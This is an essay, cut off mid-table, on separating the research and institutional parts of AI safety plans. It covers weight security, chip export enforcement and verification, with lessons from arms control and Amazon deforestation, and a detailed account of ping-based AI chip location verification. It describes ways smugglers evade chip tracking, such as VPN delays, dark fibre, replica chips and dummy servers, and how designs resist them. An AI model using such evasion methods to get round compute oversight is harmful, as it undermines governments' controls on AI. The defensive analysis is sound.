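# Where research can do part of an institution's work in AI safety plans

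## Why some links in a safety plan are sorted wrongly

An AI safety plan is a set of actions meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, whether through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. Many plans cover only part of the problem, such as how to train a model that behaves well. An end-to-end plan covers all of it, from today's AI systems to a point where the danger has passed or somebody has it under control. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, says in its guide *What makes a good AI safety plan* that a plan should include every necessary action, not only those for a few months or one country. It also asks whether the money, talent and political capital are plausibly available.

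Two recent plans attempt this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a treaty that would hold back AI far beyond human ability until developers can build it safely. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which appeared in July 2026, describes a recommended course of events in which the United States and China take joint control of AI chips and delay such systems until 2040. A much shorter plan, invented for illustration, has the same skeleton:

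1. A leading developer aligns its model, meaning that it trains the model to do what the developer intends.
2. The developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from thieves.
3. Governments enforce limits on rival developers, at home and abroad, so that nobody less careful overtakes the leader.
4. States gain enough time to agree on lasting rules.

All four steps have to succeed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, however carefully the developer aligned it. A rival that faces no limits can force the developer to choose between being cautious and keeping its lead. The essay *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* describes many plans as chains of this sort, and counts eight conditions in Google DeepMind's plan of April 2025. That plan could fail if any one of them does not hold. If four conditions each have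 a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of one another, all four hold about 66 per cent of the time. With eight conditions, the chance is 43 per cent. The essay recommends breadth, meaning several courses of action that depend on different conditions. Breadth helps, but a planner still has to know what a condition consists of before looking for a way to strengthen it or work around it.

A link is a condition, inside or outside the laboratory, that must hold for a safety plan to work. The research component of a link is the part that a new finding, method or tool would change. Institutional capacity is a public body's or company's staff, money, expertise, legal authority and willingness to act.

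Preventing the theft of model weights takes both research and institutional work. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), proposes limiting the number of people who can access the weights on their own. The research component is to build interfaces through which researchers can do their ordinary work, and to harden those interfaces against attack. The company also needs a security team, a budget, and managers who will make impatient researchers use the interfaces.

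### What the links depend on

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running large models. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, treats them as a promising point of control because frontier AI needs computing power and governments could control where the hardware goes or change how it works. In *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten commentary on AI 2040, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, points out that only a few companies design such chips and only a few factories make them.

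Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They are data, so a thief can copy them and have the model without paying to train it.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. The chip signs with a secret key stored inside it, and an outsider checks the signature with a matching public key. The statement is only as trustworthy as the chip's security.

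An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Shah and colleagues use sets of tasks that stand in for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and define a measurable score at which a model needs safeguards.

Verification means checking that a party follows a rule or an agreement. For large-scale computing, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into confirming that the uses a party declares comply with the rules and confirming that it has no undeclared uses. Verification and evaluation often work together. A rule might require that a model score below some limit on an evaluation, and verification would then confirm that the model in the data centre is the one the testers examined.

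### Where people usually file them

People usually class alignment as research and the other three links as politics. Shah and colleagues call technical work "only half of the picture", with governance as its complement. They leave out harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions. A commenter on *What's the short timeline plan*, a post by the evaluation researcher Marius Hobbhahn, similarly distinguished a plan that relies on technical tools from one that relies on governance tools.

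Security is one link that different documents sort differently. The commenter counted major improvements in security among the governance tools, while Shah and colleagues count security for model weights among the technical ones. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual map of the field, leaves out products and what its compilers call "technical policy". Its examples of omitted work include data centres at SL4, a security grade meant to withstand most attacks by leading state hackers. So protecting weights is treated as research in one document, governance in another and something close to a product in a third. Any survey has to leave things out, and the compilers list their omissions openly. The harm comes when a funder assumes that work outside the survey isn't research.

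Research can contribute even to agreement between states, which looks like the most purely political part of the invented plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that verification risks leaking sensitive information, which gives governments a reason to refuse inspectors. A method that proves a claim about a data centre without revealing the models inside would remove that reason, though governments might still have others. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects near-term research and state policy to improve the prospects of agreement by reducing costs and security concerns.

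Alignment takes more than research. A developer that finds a flaw in its model a week before release needs managers willing to postpone the release.

### A name for the middle ground

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". It uses "governance" to mean the structures and processes through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI.

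They describe three uses for such work. It can show where action is needed. For example, someone who tracks progress in AI-made video can better predict the risk of deepfakes, and so the need for a response. It can also help officials assess their options, since the choice between a duty to register and a duty to disclose, for instance, may depend on technical details. Finally, it can supply designs for enforcement, incentives or compliance. A reliable way to evaluate a model that outsiders can query but not inspect, for example, would let independent auditors check more of what a safety rule requires. In the invented plan, the three uses might be estimating how fast a rival could catch up, comparing limits on chip sales with limits on chip use, and building the device that detects a breach.

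Their catalogue of open technical problems includes verifying where chips are, verifying what chips compute and preventing the theft of models. These problems all belong to links that people usually assign to politicians. Reuel and colleagues' definition mostly leaves out alignment because it excludes work that directly makes AI systems safer. They also warn against techno-solutionism, which means relying on technical fixes alone for social problems that often involve values, and they write that solving every problem in the catalogue would not solve AI governance. The definition describes a kind of work, but finding out how much of a particular link that work could do requires a separate method.

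### When a mixed link goes under politics

People who file a mixed link under politics expect it to hold once leaders decide that it should, so no one sponsors the research it needs until the decision is close. But research has a lead time, the time between starting work on a tool and putting it into use.

Verification would take years to set up. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for monitoring AI 2040's inspected data centres is one to two years from being ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One such scheme would involve building and installing special hardware and setting up a data centre that all sides have checked.

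In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranks plans by the political will they require. He envisages about ten years for safety work with strong international cooperation, one to three years with action by the US government, and two to nine months with only a leading company's head start. If work on a tool that takes two years starts only when the tool is needed, it still fits comfortably within ten years. But it uses up most or all of the time that the US government could secure, and it finishes long after the company's head start has ended.

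The weights link has the same problem. Under an if-then commitment, a company promises to halt development if a model reaches some dangerous capability before the matching safeguards are ready. A speaker in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, warned that stronger models may require security against states, or arguments about control and alignment, that might not be technically possible today. A company might then be unable to meet such a standard even if its board decided to.

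The shortage of tools became public in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that had 1,324 signatures when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors. They did not ask for a pause. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the signatories believe the tools for a slowdown are currently unavailable. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked with the White House about building them so that the government would have the option of a slowdown later.

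In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but they conclude that their preferred way of pacing will be impossible to implement without preparation now. They put their recommendations for state capacity and verification technology under separate headings, which is a sensible way to budget for a mixed link.

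*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies 20 mechanisms by feasibility. Most of the highly feasible ones serve monitoring or administrative enforcement. The ones most needed to verify treaties, including on-chip meters, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches, are still in research and development.

This research has some funding. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's own pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes all its findings, including the negative ones. The scale of this work is modest, which is more telling because Amodo builds such hardware and has an interest in the field's growth. Baker and colleagues are concerned with rules on thousands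 of chips running for months. They expect investment, pilots and red teaming to determine whether states that turn to verification will find a few immature options or many proven ones.

### When a mixed link goes under research

Classifying a mixed link as research makes a working prototype look like the end of the job. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, excludes policy research from its scope. But it covers hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or attached to an AI chip that report, prove or limit how the chip is used. It identifies the engineering challenge of implementing and integrating these mechanisms as the main barrier to their use.

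One of its examples is a mechanism that blocks computing jobs that fail an authentication check. Engineers can build the check, but somebody else has to decide who receives credentials, withdraw them when necessary, hear complaints from customers blocked by mistake, and pursue firms that tamper with the chip. The document's introduction does state that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for AI safety as a whole, but the entry on chips presents the problem as one of engineering.

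Baker and colleagues guard against this better. They list research tasks for secure chips, such as open designs and resistance to tampering, separately from the adoption of those designs into leading AI chips, which a chip company has to carry out. They also separate the question of whether a state can verify a rule from whether the rule then does any good. For example, a government could prove that it trained a model with less than the permitted amount of computation, and the model could still be dangerous.

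Friedman raised a version of this objection to AI 2040 in July 2026, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken an obligation, but cannot give either state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He adds that even a scheme its supporters call trustless requires trust in the declared quantities of computing power, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. He is right about that list, and much of it consists of people whom somebody has to appoint and pay. His argument is weaker as a case against building the monitors, because states that cannot detect a breach have even less reason to stay in the agreement.

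This error does harm when a rule depends on the tool. A legislature that counts the link as finished sets aside no money for inspectors, and a regulator accepts evidence that is too weak for its purpose. Evaluations already face this problem. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot establish what governance frameworks ask developers to show. Chip tracking, whose readiness is still disputed, could lead to the same mistake. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research and infrastructure have made substantial progress, cheats will probably find ways round verification that relies on chips and the devices attached to them.

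*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) offers a better way to sort problems. It separates cases where practitioners appear to agree on what to do but fall short in doing it from other kinds of open problems. It also identifies who is best placed to act, whether developers, regulators, standards bodies, researchers or outside evaluators. Funding another prototype does very little when the shortfall is in implementation.

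## How to separate the research part of a link

To find the research component of a link, a planner can state the link as a claim, list the functions the claim depends on, ask two questions about each function, and classify the research that might help. This method, which includes a simple formula for enforcement, is an original proposal that nobody has yet tried on a full safety plan. The evidence for it comes from older fields, mainly arms control, forest protection and public health, where governments have long experience of what better monitoring does and doesn't achieve.

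### State the link as a claim

"Export enforcement" is a topic, so it cannot be true or false. A usable version might read: "In 2027, if a buyer excluded by the export rules obtains more than 10,000 restricted chips, the exporting government finds out and cuts off the supply within 90 days." The numbers are invented, but a claim needs numbers of this kind. Without them, two people can agree that enforcement matters and not notice that they disagree about how much is enough.

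Baker and colleagues do this for verification. They break the claim that a party has made no forbidden use of large-scale computing into four smaller claims that together guarantee it. The four are that the party's models and their outputs came about as it declared, that the evaluation results are correct, that the party has accounted for all use of its known data centres, and that it has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The breakdown also helps to predict how a party would cheat. It would violate whichever claim the inspectors are worst at checking, so the whole scheme is about as strong as its weakest check, unless the party spreads small violations over several claims.

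Baker and colleagues discuss how to detect a breach, but not which organisations should do the checking or how states should respond. A safety plan needs both of these, as well as rules worth enforcing, so its claims have to cover them too.

### List the functions

Most links that involve a rule need seven functions. The right-hand column applies them to the invented claim about exports.

| Function | What somebody has to do | In the export example |
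|---|---|---|
| Write the rule | Define a violation | Specify the chips, buyers and uses that the rule covers |
| Observe | Gather information on what people are doing | Find out where the chips are |
| Judge | Settle whether the information shows a violation | Tell a smuggled chip from one that is switched off |
| Decide | Choose whether and how to respond | Open a case, or let it pass |
| Compel | Make the response take effect | Seize goods, collect fines, stop further sales |
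| Pay | Fund all of the above | Find money for equipment, investigators and lawyers |
| Be accepted as legitimate | Keep the consent of people whose cooperation the rule needs | Persuade buyers and foreign governments that tracking is not spying |

Judging is easy to mistake for part of observing. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismology could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev proposed three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. Better seismology could have reduced the doubt, but someone would still have had to decide how much was tolerable. The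 treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

A tool can lose legitimacy even before it is in use. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the chip company Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the dispute as an early sign of the backlash that enforcement features in chips could provoke. The problem also arises within a country. Holland (2020) argues in *Coercion Gaps* that fines, jail sentences and seizures can turn people against an institution even when they broadly support its aims.

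### Ask what would still block each function

The planner now puts two questions to each of the seven functions:

1. If a perfect tool were free tomorrow, what would still block this function?
2. If full political will existed tomorrow, what would still block it?

If a perfect tool existed, the work still left to do would be the institutional part. If there were full political will instead, the work left would be a mixture of problems that nobody knows how to solve and tasks that simply take time, such as training investigators. Only the unsolved problems belong to the research part, since a research grant does nothing to speed up a recruitment drive.

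Both questions can be answered for Brazil's campaign against illegal clearing of the Amazon forest. Until the early 2000s the federal enforcement agency, Ibama, relied mostly on its own intelligence and on tips to a hotline. Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2019) explain in *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* why this worked badly. Officers usually reached a clearing after the work had finished and the tractors had gone, too late to seize or destroy the equipment, which was one of the few penalties that hurt. With full political will, the government would have paid for more patrols, but Ibama would still have struggled to find fresh clearings in about 4.2 million square kilometres. In 2004 Brazil introduced DETER, a system that compares satellite images over time and sends Ibama the coordinates of new clearings.

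Once the alerts were in place, the remaining obstacle was getting officials to act on them. MapBiomas, a Brazilian land-mapping initiative, compared its deforestation alerts for the whole country with official records from January 2019 to March 2022. It found that federal authorities had acted on 2.17 per cent of the alerts, accounting for 13.1 per cent of the deforested area. The difference suggests that officers concentrated on the larger clearings. Some states also acted on their own, so the federal figure understates the total response. Still, better satellites would not have dealt with the alerts that officials already had but did not act on.

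The satellite system was still in place when the government changed. Brasil de Fato's *Deforestation alerts in 2023 fall by half in the Amazon* (2024) reports that the area under alert in the Amazon fell from 10,277 square kilometres in 2022 to 5,141 in 2023, the first year of President Lula's third term. Alerts rose that year in the Cerrado, Brazil's great savanna. Comparing two years cannot separate the effect of enforcement from everything else that changed, and the rise in the Cerrado shows that a willing president does not get the same result everywhere. *Decline in deforestation alerts highlights the impact of public policies* (Subtil, 2026) reports a further fall of 37.2 per cent in the Amazon between August 2025 and June 2026 compared with the same months a year earlier, which the science director of the research institute IPAM credits to political will.

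Political scientists already distinguish between a state that cannot enforce a law and one that chooses not to. Holland (2015), in *Voting for Forbearance*, uses "forbearance" for intentional leniency towards lawbreakers that a government could later reverse. To identify it, Holland first checks whether the state has the staff and budget to enforce the law. If it does, the next steps are to check whether politicians want enforcement and then whether they could change their minds. Politicians can have good electoral reasons for leniency. In a survey experiment in Bogotá, 60 per cent of poor voters thought that a candidate who promised not to enforce certain laws served their interests, against 25 per cent for a candidate who planned to enforce them. A government that wants chip sales or a trade deal could have a comparable reason to be lenient with smugglers.

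Holland warns that governments can avoid enforcing a law by withholding staff and money, so an agency that seems unable to enforce a law may lack resources because its government doesn't want the law enforced. A planner should check whether the agency has asked for more resources, and who turned it down.

### Classify the research

Research can relate to a function in four ways. It can be a substitute, a complement, a precondition or irrelevant.

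A substitute lets an institution reach the same result with less of its own capacity. DETER was a partial substitute for Ibama's intelligence work on the ground. Assunção and colleagues used cloud cover, which DETER's satellites cannot see through, to estimate the effect of monitoring and enforcement. They studied 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016 and adjusted for rainfall, temperature and other differences. Cloudier municipalities received fewer fines, which suggests that officers went there less, and had more deforestation the following year. Cutting monitoring and enforcement by half would raise deforestation by an estimated 44 per cent. This estimate covers the satellites and the officers together, so a planner cannot use it to work out how many officers the satellites replaced.

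A complement's value depends on the institution's own capacity. In Udaipur, India, a non-governmental organisation recorded whether government nurses came to work, and the government took steps to punish the worst absentees. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster report in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* that this worked extremely well at first. But within months the local health administration was letting nurses claim more and more "exempt days", and after 18 months the scheme had no effect, because accurate records helped only while the administration was prepared to use them.

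Taking the decision away from officials and making penalties automatic looks more attractive where officials do not want the result, and less so where they want it and know things that the tool cannot detect. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary of the same experiment, blames the discretion that supervisors had. But discretion can also be valuable. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at some industrial plants, assigning the extra visits at random. The plants' compliance rose only slightly. The regulator targeted its own inspections much better, and Duflo and colleagues estimate that these cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

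A precondition is something an institution needs to perform a function, however much capacity and will it has. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an arms control deal needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating, but not so much that it exposes the monitored state to attack. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions. Between the world wars, Britain feared revealing its military weaknesses, so it resisted the inspections that broad arms limits would have required. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the building of large warships, which spies could track without inspectors. For states that want limits on AI but fear inspectors, a way to prove compliance without revealing their secrets is a precondition for an agreement.

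*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier, because the information it collects can also give the other side a military advantage. Such technology may lack what Daley calls "filterability", which means that the inspected state can separate the evidence of compliance from its other secrets and check what the monitor collected and kept. Research on filterability could make an agreement possible where research that only made sensors more sensitive would make one harder to reach.

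Research is irrelevant to a function if its success would not change the outcome. During the Nixon-era arms talks, American negotiators had instructions to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. *The politics of verification*, a Reagan-era chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, cites the chief American negotiator's view that Nixon must have known the Soviets were unlikely to accept this demand. A better inspection method might have removed the excuse, but it would not have given Nixon a reason to want the ban. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that both sides must be open to a deal before it is worth working out how to enforce one.

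That classification can change quickly. SIPRI observes that a technical problem stays solved, while political progress can reverse almost overnight. Political hostility can reverse too. Because tools take time to develop, a funder might reasonably pay for one that is irrelevant to this year's politics but would be a precondition if talks opened in three years.

A tool is classified separately for each function it affects. DETER was a substitute in observing but a complement in compelling, because an alert helps with seizing a tractor only if an officer goes to the site.

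### A formula for enforcement

For a link that depends on enforcing a rule, a simple product shows how observing fits with the later functions:

*chance of consequences = chance of detection × chance of action once detected × chance that the action works*

The reasoning goes back at least to Fred Iklé, who later headed the US arms control agency. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his argument that detecting violations "is not enough", because the consequences of detection determine whether the violator gains in the end.

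Suppose an agency detects one violation in five, acts on one in ten of those it detects, and always succeeds when it acts. The numbers are invented.

| Case | Detection | Action once detected | Action works | Chance of consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Better detection | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| More action | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |

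The better tool quadruples the result, but the agency that acts more often does slightly better with the old tool. Even perfect detection would give only 0.10 if an agency still ignored nine cases in ten. Detection is a complement to action, so the same improvement in detection, from 0.2 to 0.8, adds 0.06 when an agency acts on a tenth of detected cases and 0.30 when it acts on half.

Penalties must be very large when the chance of punishment is small. If a smuggler makes $10 million from a violation and keeps it even when punished, a 0.02 chance of punishment requires a penalty above $500 million for smuggling to lose money on average. The penalty must exceed $125 million at a chance of 0.08, and $100 million at 0.10.

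The chance that the action works deserves more attention than the invented example gives it. In AI, it may depend mostly on speed. Daley notes that if a monitoring system finds a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, it provides information but no warning. The chance of detection might then be near 1 and the chance that the action works near 0.

### When evidence changes the response

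The formula assumes that detection and action don't affect each other. In practice, better evidence can make action more likely, and a small increase is enough to reverse the ranking in the table. If the tool that raises detection to 0.8 also raises action from 0.1 to 0.125, the result equals that of the more active agency. If it raises action to 0.3, the result is 0.24, more than twice as high.

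DETER probably had this kind of effect, since its early alerts gave officers a better chance of arriving while the machinery was still there. *The Political Economy of Public Sector Absence* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence from a randomised trial in Punjab, Pakistan, in rural clinics whose doctors were absent more than two thirds of the time. Giving inspectors smartphones that recorded the time and place of each visit led to more inspections, but no clear rise in average attendance. The researchers also varied how senior officials saw the results. When the officials' screen marked a clinic in bright red for poor attendance, its doctors' later attendance rose by 27 percentage points.

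Politics limited even this effect. The red flags worked only in constituencies with close electoral competition, and there only for doctors without connections to a local politician. Forty per cent of the health officials Callen and colleagues interviewed said that a politician had interfered with their attempt to punish an employee in the previous year. So evidence can make action more likely when officials would act if they noticed the problem, but it does much less when somebody powerful is protecting the violator. More evidence could even make action less likely at an agency with more leads than investigators.

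Between states, the evidence also has to convince governments that did not collect it. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, which damaged trust in later American claims. But Roberts also suspects some governments find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to join in punishing anyone. Attestations that several states can check for themselves would help persuade governments with honest doubts, but would do little to persuade those that dispute evidence because it is convenient.

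Coe and Vaynman's formal model shows how much depends on the response. For a deal without inspections, they derive this condition:

*δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The square brackets therefore contain the chance that cheating becomes known. S is the surplus from the deal, which the cheat stands to lose. On the right, W is what the cheat could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it gets under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The factor δ discounts future gains and losses. The deal can hold if the expected loss on the left is at least as large as the temptation on the right. In this model, detected cheating always ends the deal and triggers the punishment. The enforcement formula has a separate term for action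 because real governments sometimes detect a violation and do nothing.

### What violators believe

Consequences that follow a violation may stop the next one, but deterrence depends on what people expect before they act. To predict behaviour, the formula should therefore use the violator's own estimates, which may be far from the true values. Assunção and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in deforestation. Potential offenders may have concluded that they were more likely to be punished, or they may have lost the equipment they needed to clear more forest. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to a planner because a belief in punishment can collapse as soon as people notice that officials have stopped responding, whereas destroyed equipment remains unusable.

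Roberts quotes Iklé's warning that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". A chip smuggler who expects to reopen under another company name is in much the same position. Secret monitoring can catch violators, but it cannot deter anyone who does not know or suspect that it exists. An agency that publicises its successful cases may therefore deter more smuggling with the tools it already has, provided it keeps bringing cases.

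## Tracking where AI chips are

Export rules settle who may buy an advanced AI chip, but a chip can change hands several times after its first sale, and officials have no routine way to find out where it ends up. Research on location verification addresses this gap. In the invented claim about exports, it addresses the observing function. In the version closest to wide use, which is ping-based, a server at a known place sends the chip a short message, or ping, and times the answer.

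Most export rules apply to whole countries, so a method for locating AI chips needs to be hard to fake more than it needs to be precise. This makes GPS a poor fit. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared three families of methods. GPS can fix a position to within about 3 to 100 metres, but an attacker can fake the signals for around $200. Signals from phone masts and wifi routers are accurate to roughly 50 to 500 metres in cities, but they also rely on insecure protocols. Timing is accurate only to within 10 to 1,000 km, but it is much harder to fake. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre.

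### From a reply time to a distance

An unsigned design document, which builds on the IAPS paper and is also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how such a system would work:

1. A company or agency sets up trusted servers, or landmarks, at places it has confirmed.
2. The chip's owner lets their messages through the data centre's firewall. Most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same machine passes the messages along.
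3. A landmark sends a fresh challenge, such as a random number it has never used before, so that nobody can record an old answer and replay it.
4. The chip signs the challenge with its own secret key, as in attestation, and the landmark checks the signature.
5. The landmark times the exchange on its own clock. It repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest result, because congestion only ever lengthens a trip.
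6. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance, which draws a circle around it on the map. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.
7. The system repeats the check over hours or days and flags a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

The ordinary processor in step 2 must never hold a copy of the key. If it did, an owner could leave the processor behind to answer the pings and ship the chip elsewhere.

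The conversion in step 6 uses a short formula:

*maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Light travels about 200 km a millisecond in optical fibre. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's signed reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal travelled at most about 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 km away.

If a smuggler has moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, the round trip is 5,000 km and takes 25 milliseconds in fibre. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, it would take almost 17 milliseconds, so no equipment can produce a genuine 10-millisecond reply from Shenzhen.

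The chip also takes time to sign. If the landmark counts that as travel time, the circle is slightly too large, which is a safe error because the chip is still inside it.

### Why a cheat can add delay but not remove it

An owner can easily delay a reply by holding it for a few milliseconds or sending it on a detour, which enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. This doesn't help a smuggler make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia, because that would require the reply to travel faster than light.

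CSIS reports that critics consider these methods highly vulnerable to faking with VPNs, proxies and artificial delays. Selective delays can indeed shift the estimated position in systems that estimate distance from reply times. But the objection fails if a system uses the reply time only as an upper limit on distance, because a VPN lengthens the route and the owner loses the fast reply that would have proved the chip was nearby.

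A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply shows very little, because it could come from a smuggled chip or from an honest owner's chip on a bad connection. Some internet providers send domestic traffic through a neighbouring country. If a provider in Kuala Lumpur routed the pings through Singapore, about 300 km away, the detour would add roughly 6 milliseconds to the round trip. The rule has to make the owner responsible for producing a fast reply, and the operator has to place landmarks close enough for honest owners to do so.

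Internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues, so it travels more slowly than light in fibre. The unsigned design has landmarks ping one another to measure typical delays, then sets the maximum distance for each delay so that about 95 per cent of the observations fall within it. This gives smaller circles than a limit based on the speed of light in fibre, but it holds only for ordinary traffic. A smuggler with dark fibre, a private cable without the usual congestion and detours, can keep a chip outside the circle and still have it reply in time.

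If ordinary traffic in the region covers at most 120,000 km a second in a straight line, the calibrated system would place the source of a 25-millisecond reply within 1,500 km of the landmark. A chip farther away in Shenzhen could reply just as fast over a perfectly direct private cable, and the system would wrongly rule out Shenzhen. A fixed requirement to answer within 10 milliseconds prevents this error but requires more landmarks. An attacker who takes over a landmark can also falsify its measurements. Designs that compare many landmarks tolerate a few compromised ones, but not a majority.

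Precision matters most near borders, because each extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 km to the radius within which the chip could be. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* reports that researchers have located machines to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. It adds that Taiwan and South Korea need especially dense coverage. For chips close to a restricted country, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests also timing signals sent through satellites, though owners would probably have to install antennas.

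### Pings compared with inspections

The broadest comparison of methods comes from Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Their report, *Tracking AI Chips*, covers five groups of methods:

- physical inspections, in which somebody visits the data centre
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends selected chips to an inspector
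- video inspections
- inventory management tools, with which owners keep track of their own hardware
- geolocation, which includes GPS, methods that infer a position from the networks a chip connects to, and pings

In an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise explained that a method for tracking chips has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification currently meet all four criteria. The other methods fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The report recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, at first let companies choose any method that meets all four.

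Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also rate on-site inspections and pings highly. They rate video only moderately effective, partly because AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a data centre that isn't there. But they disagree with CSET about mail-in inspections, which they rate highly effective. In their version, BIS picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office.

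If a tenth of a buyer's chips are missing, requests for 30 randomly chosen chips have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. The burden on honest owners is small, since data centres already swap out failed chips. One American computing centre with 1,056 chips replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could send the embassy a replica, or a different chip with the right serial number on it. Making the chip sign a challenge on arrival would expose both tricks, as long as the key was still secret. It would not stop a courier from flying the real chip back from Shenzhen in a few hours and posting it in Kuala Lumpur. CSET's stricter verdict seems right for a two-day deadline, which leaves time for that trip, whereas a ping would allow only milliseconds.

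Physical inspections have also failed. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works, and suggest that a signed reply from a running chip would be stronger evidence than a sticker. So the research behind pings can also make inspections more reliable.

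The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each of the two methods that passed would detect per dollar. Physical inspections never detected more per dollar than pings, so the ranking held across the assumptions the researchers varied. The absolute numbers are less certain, because nobody has watched real smugglers try to defeat a ping system at scale, and modelers have to assume how often smugglers would succeed.

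The ranking makes sense given the costs. Once the landmarks exist, checking another thousand chips costs almost nothing, and the system can check them every day. Each inspection, by contrast, requires people to travel again and shows only where the chips were on one day.

CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar system, with pings as the first line of detection and visits for high-risk exports or unusual readings. In the four-way classification, the ping is a partial substitute because it can replace routine observation, but inspectors are still needed for cases that a signal cannot settle.

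### Cost and lead time

The published cost estimates look far apart at first:

| Source | What the estimate covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS (2024) | A software-only system, set up and maintained for several years | Under $1 million in total |
| CSIS | The firmware update | Under $1 million |
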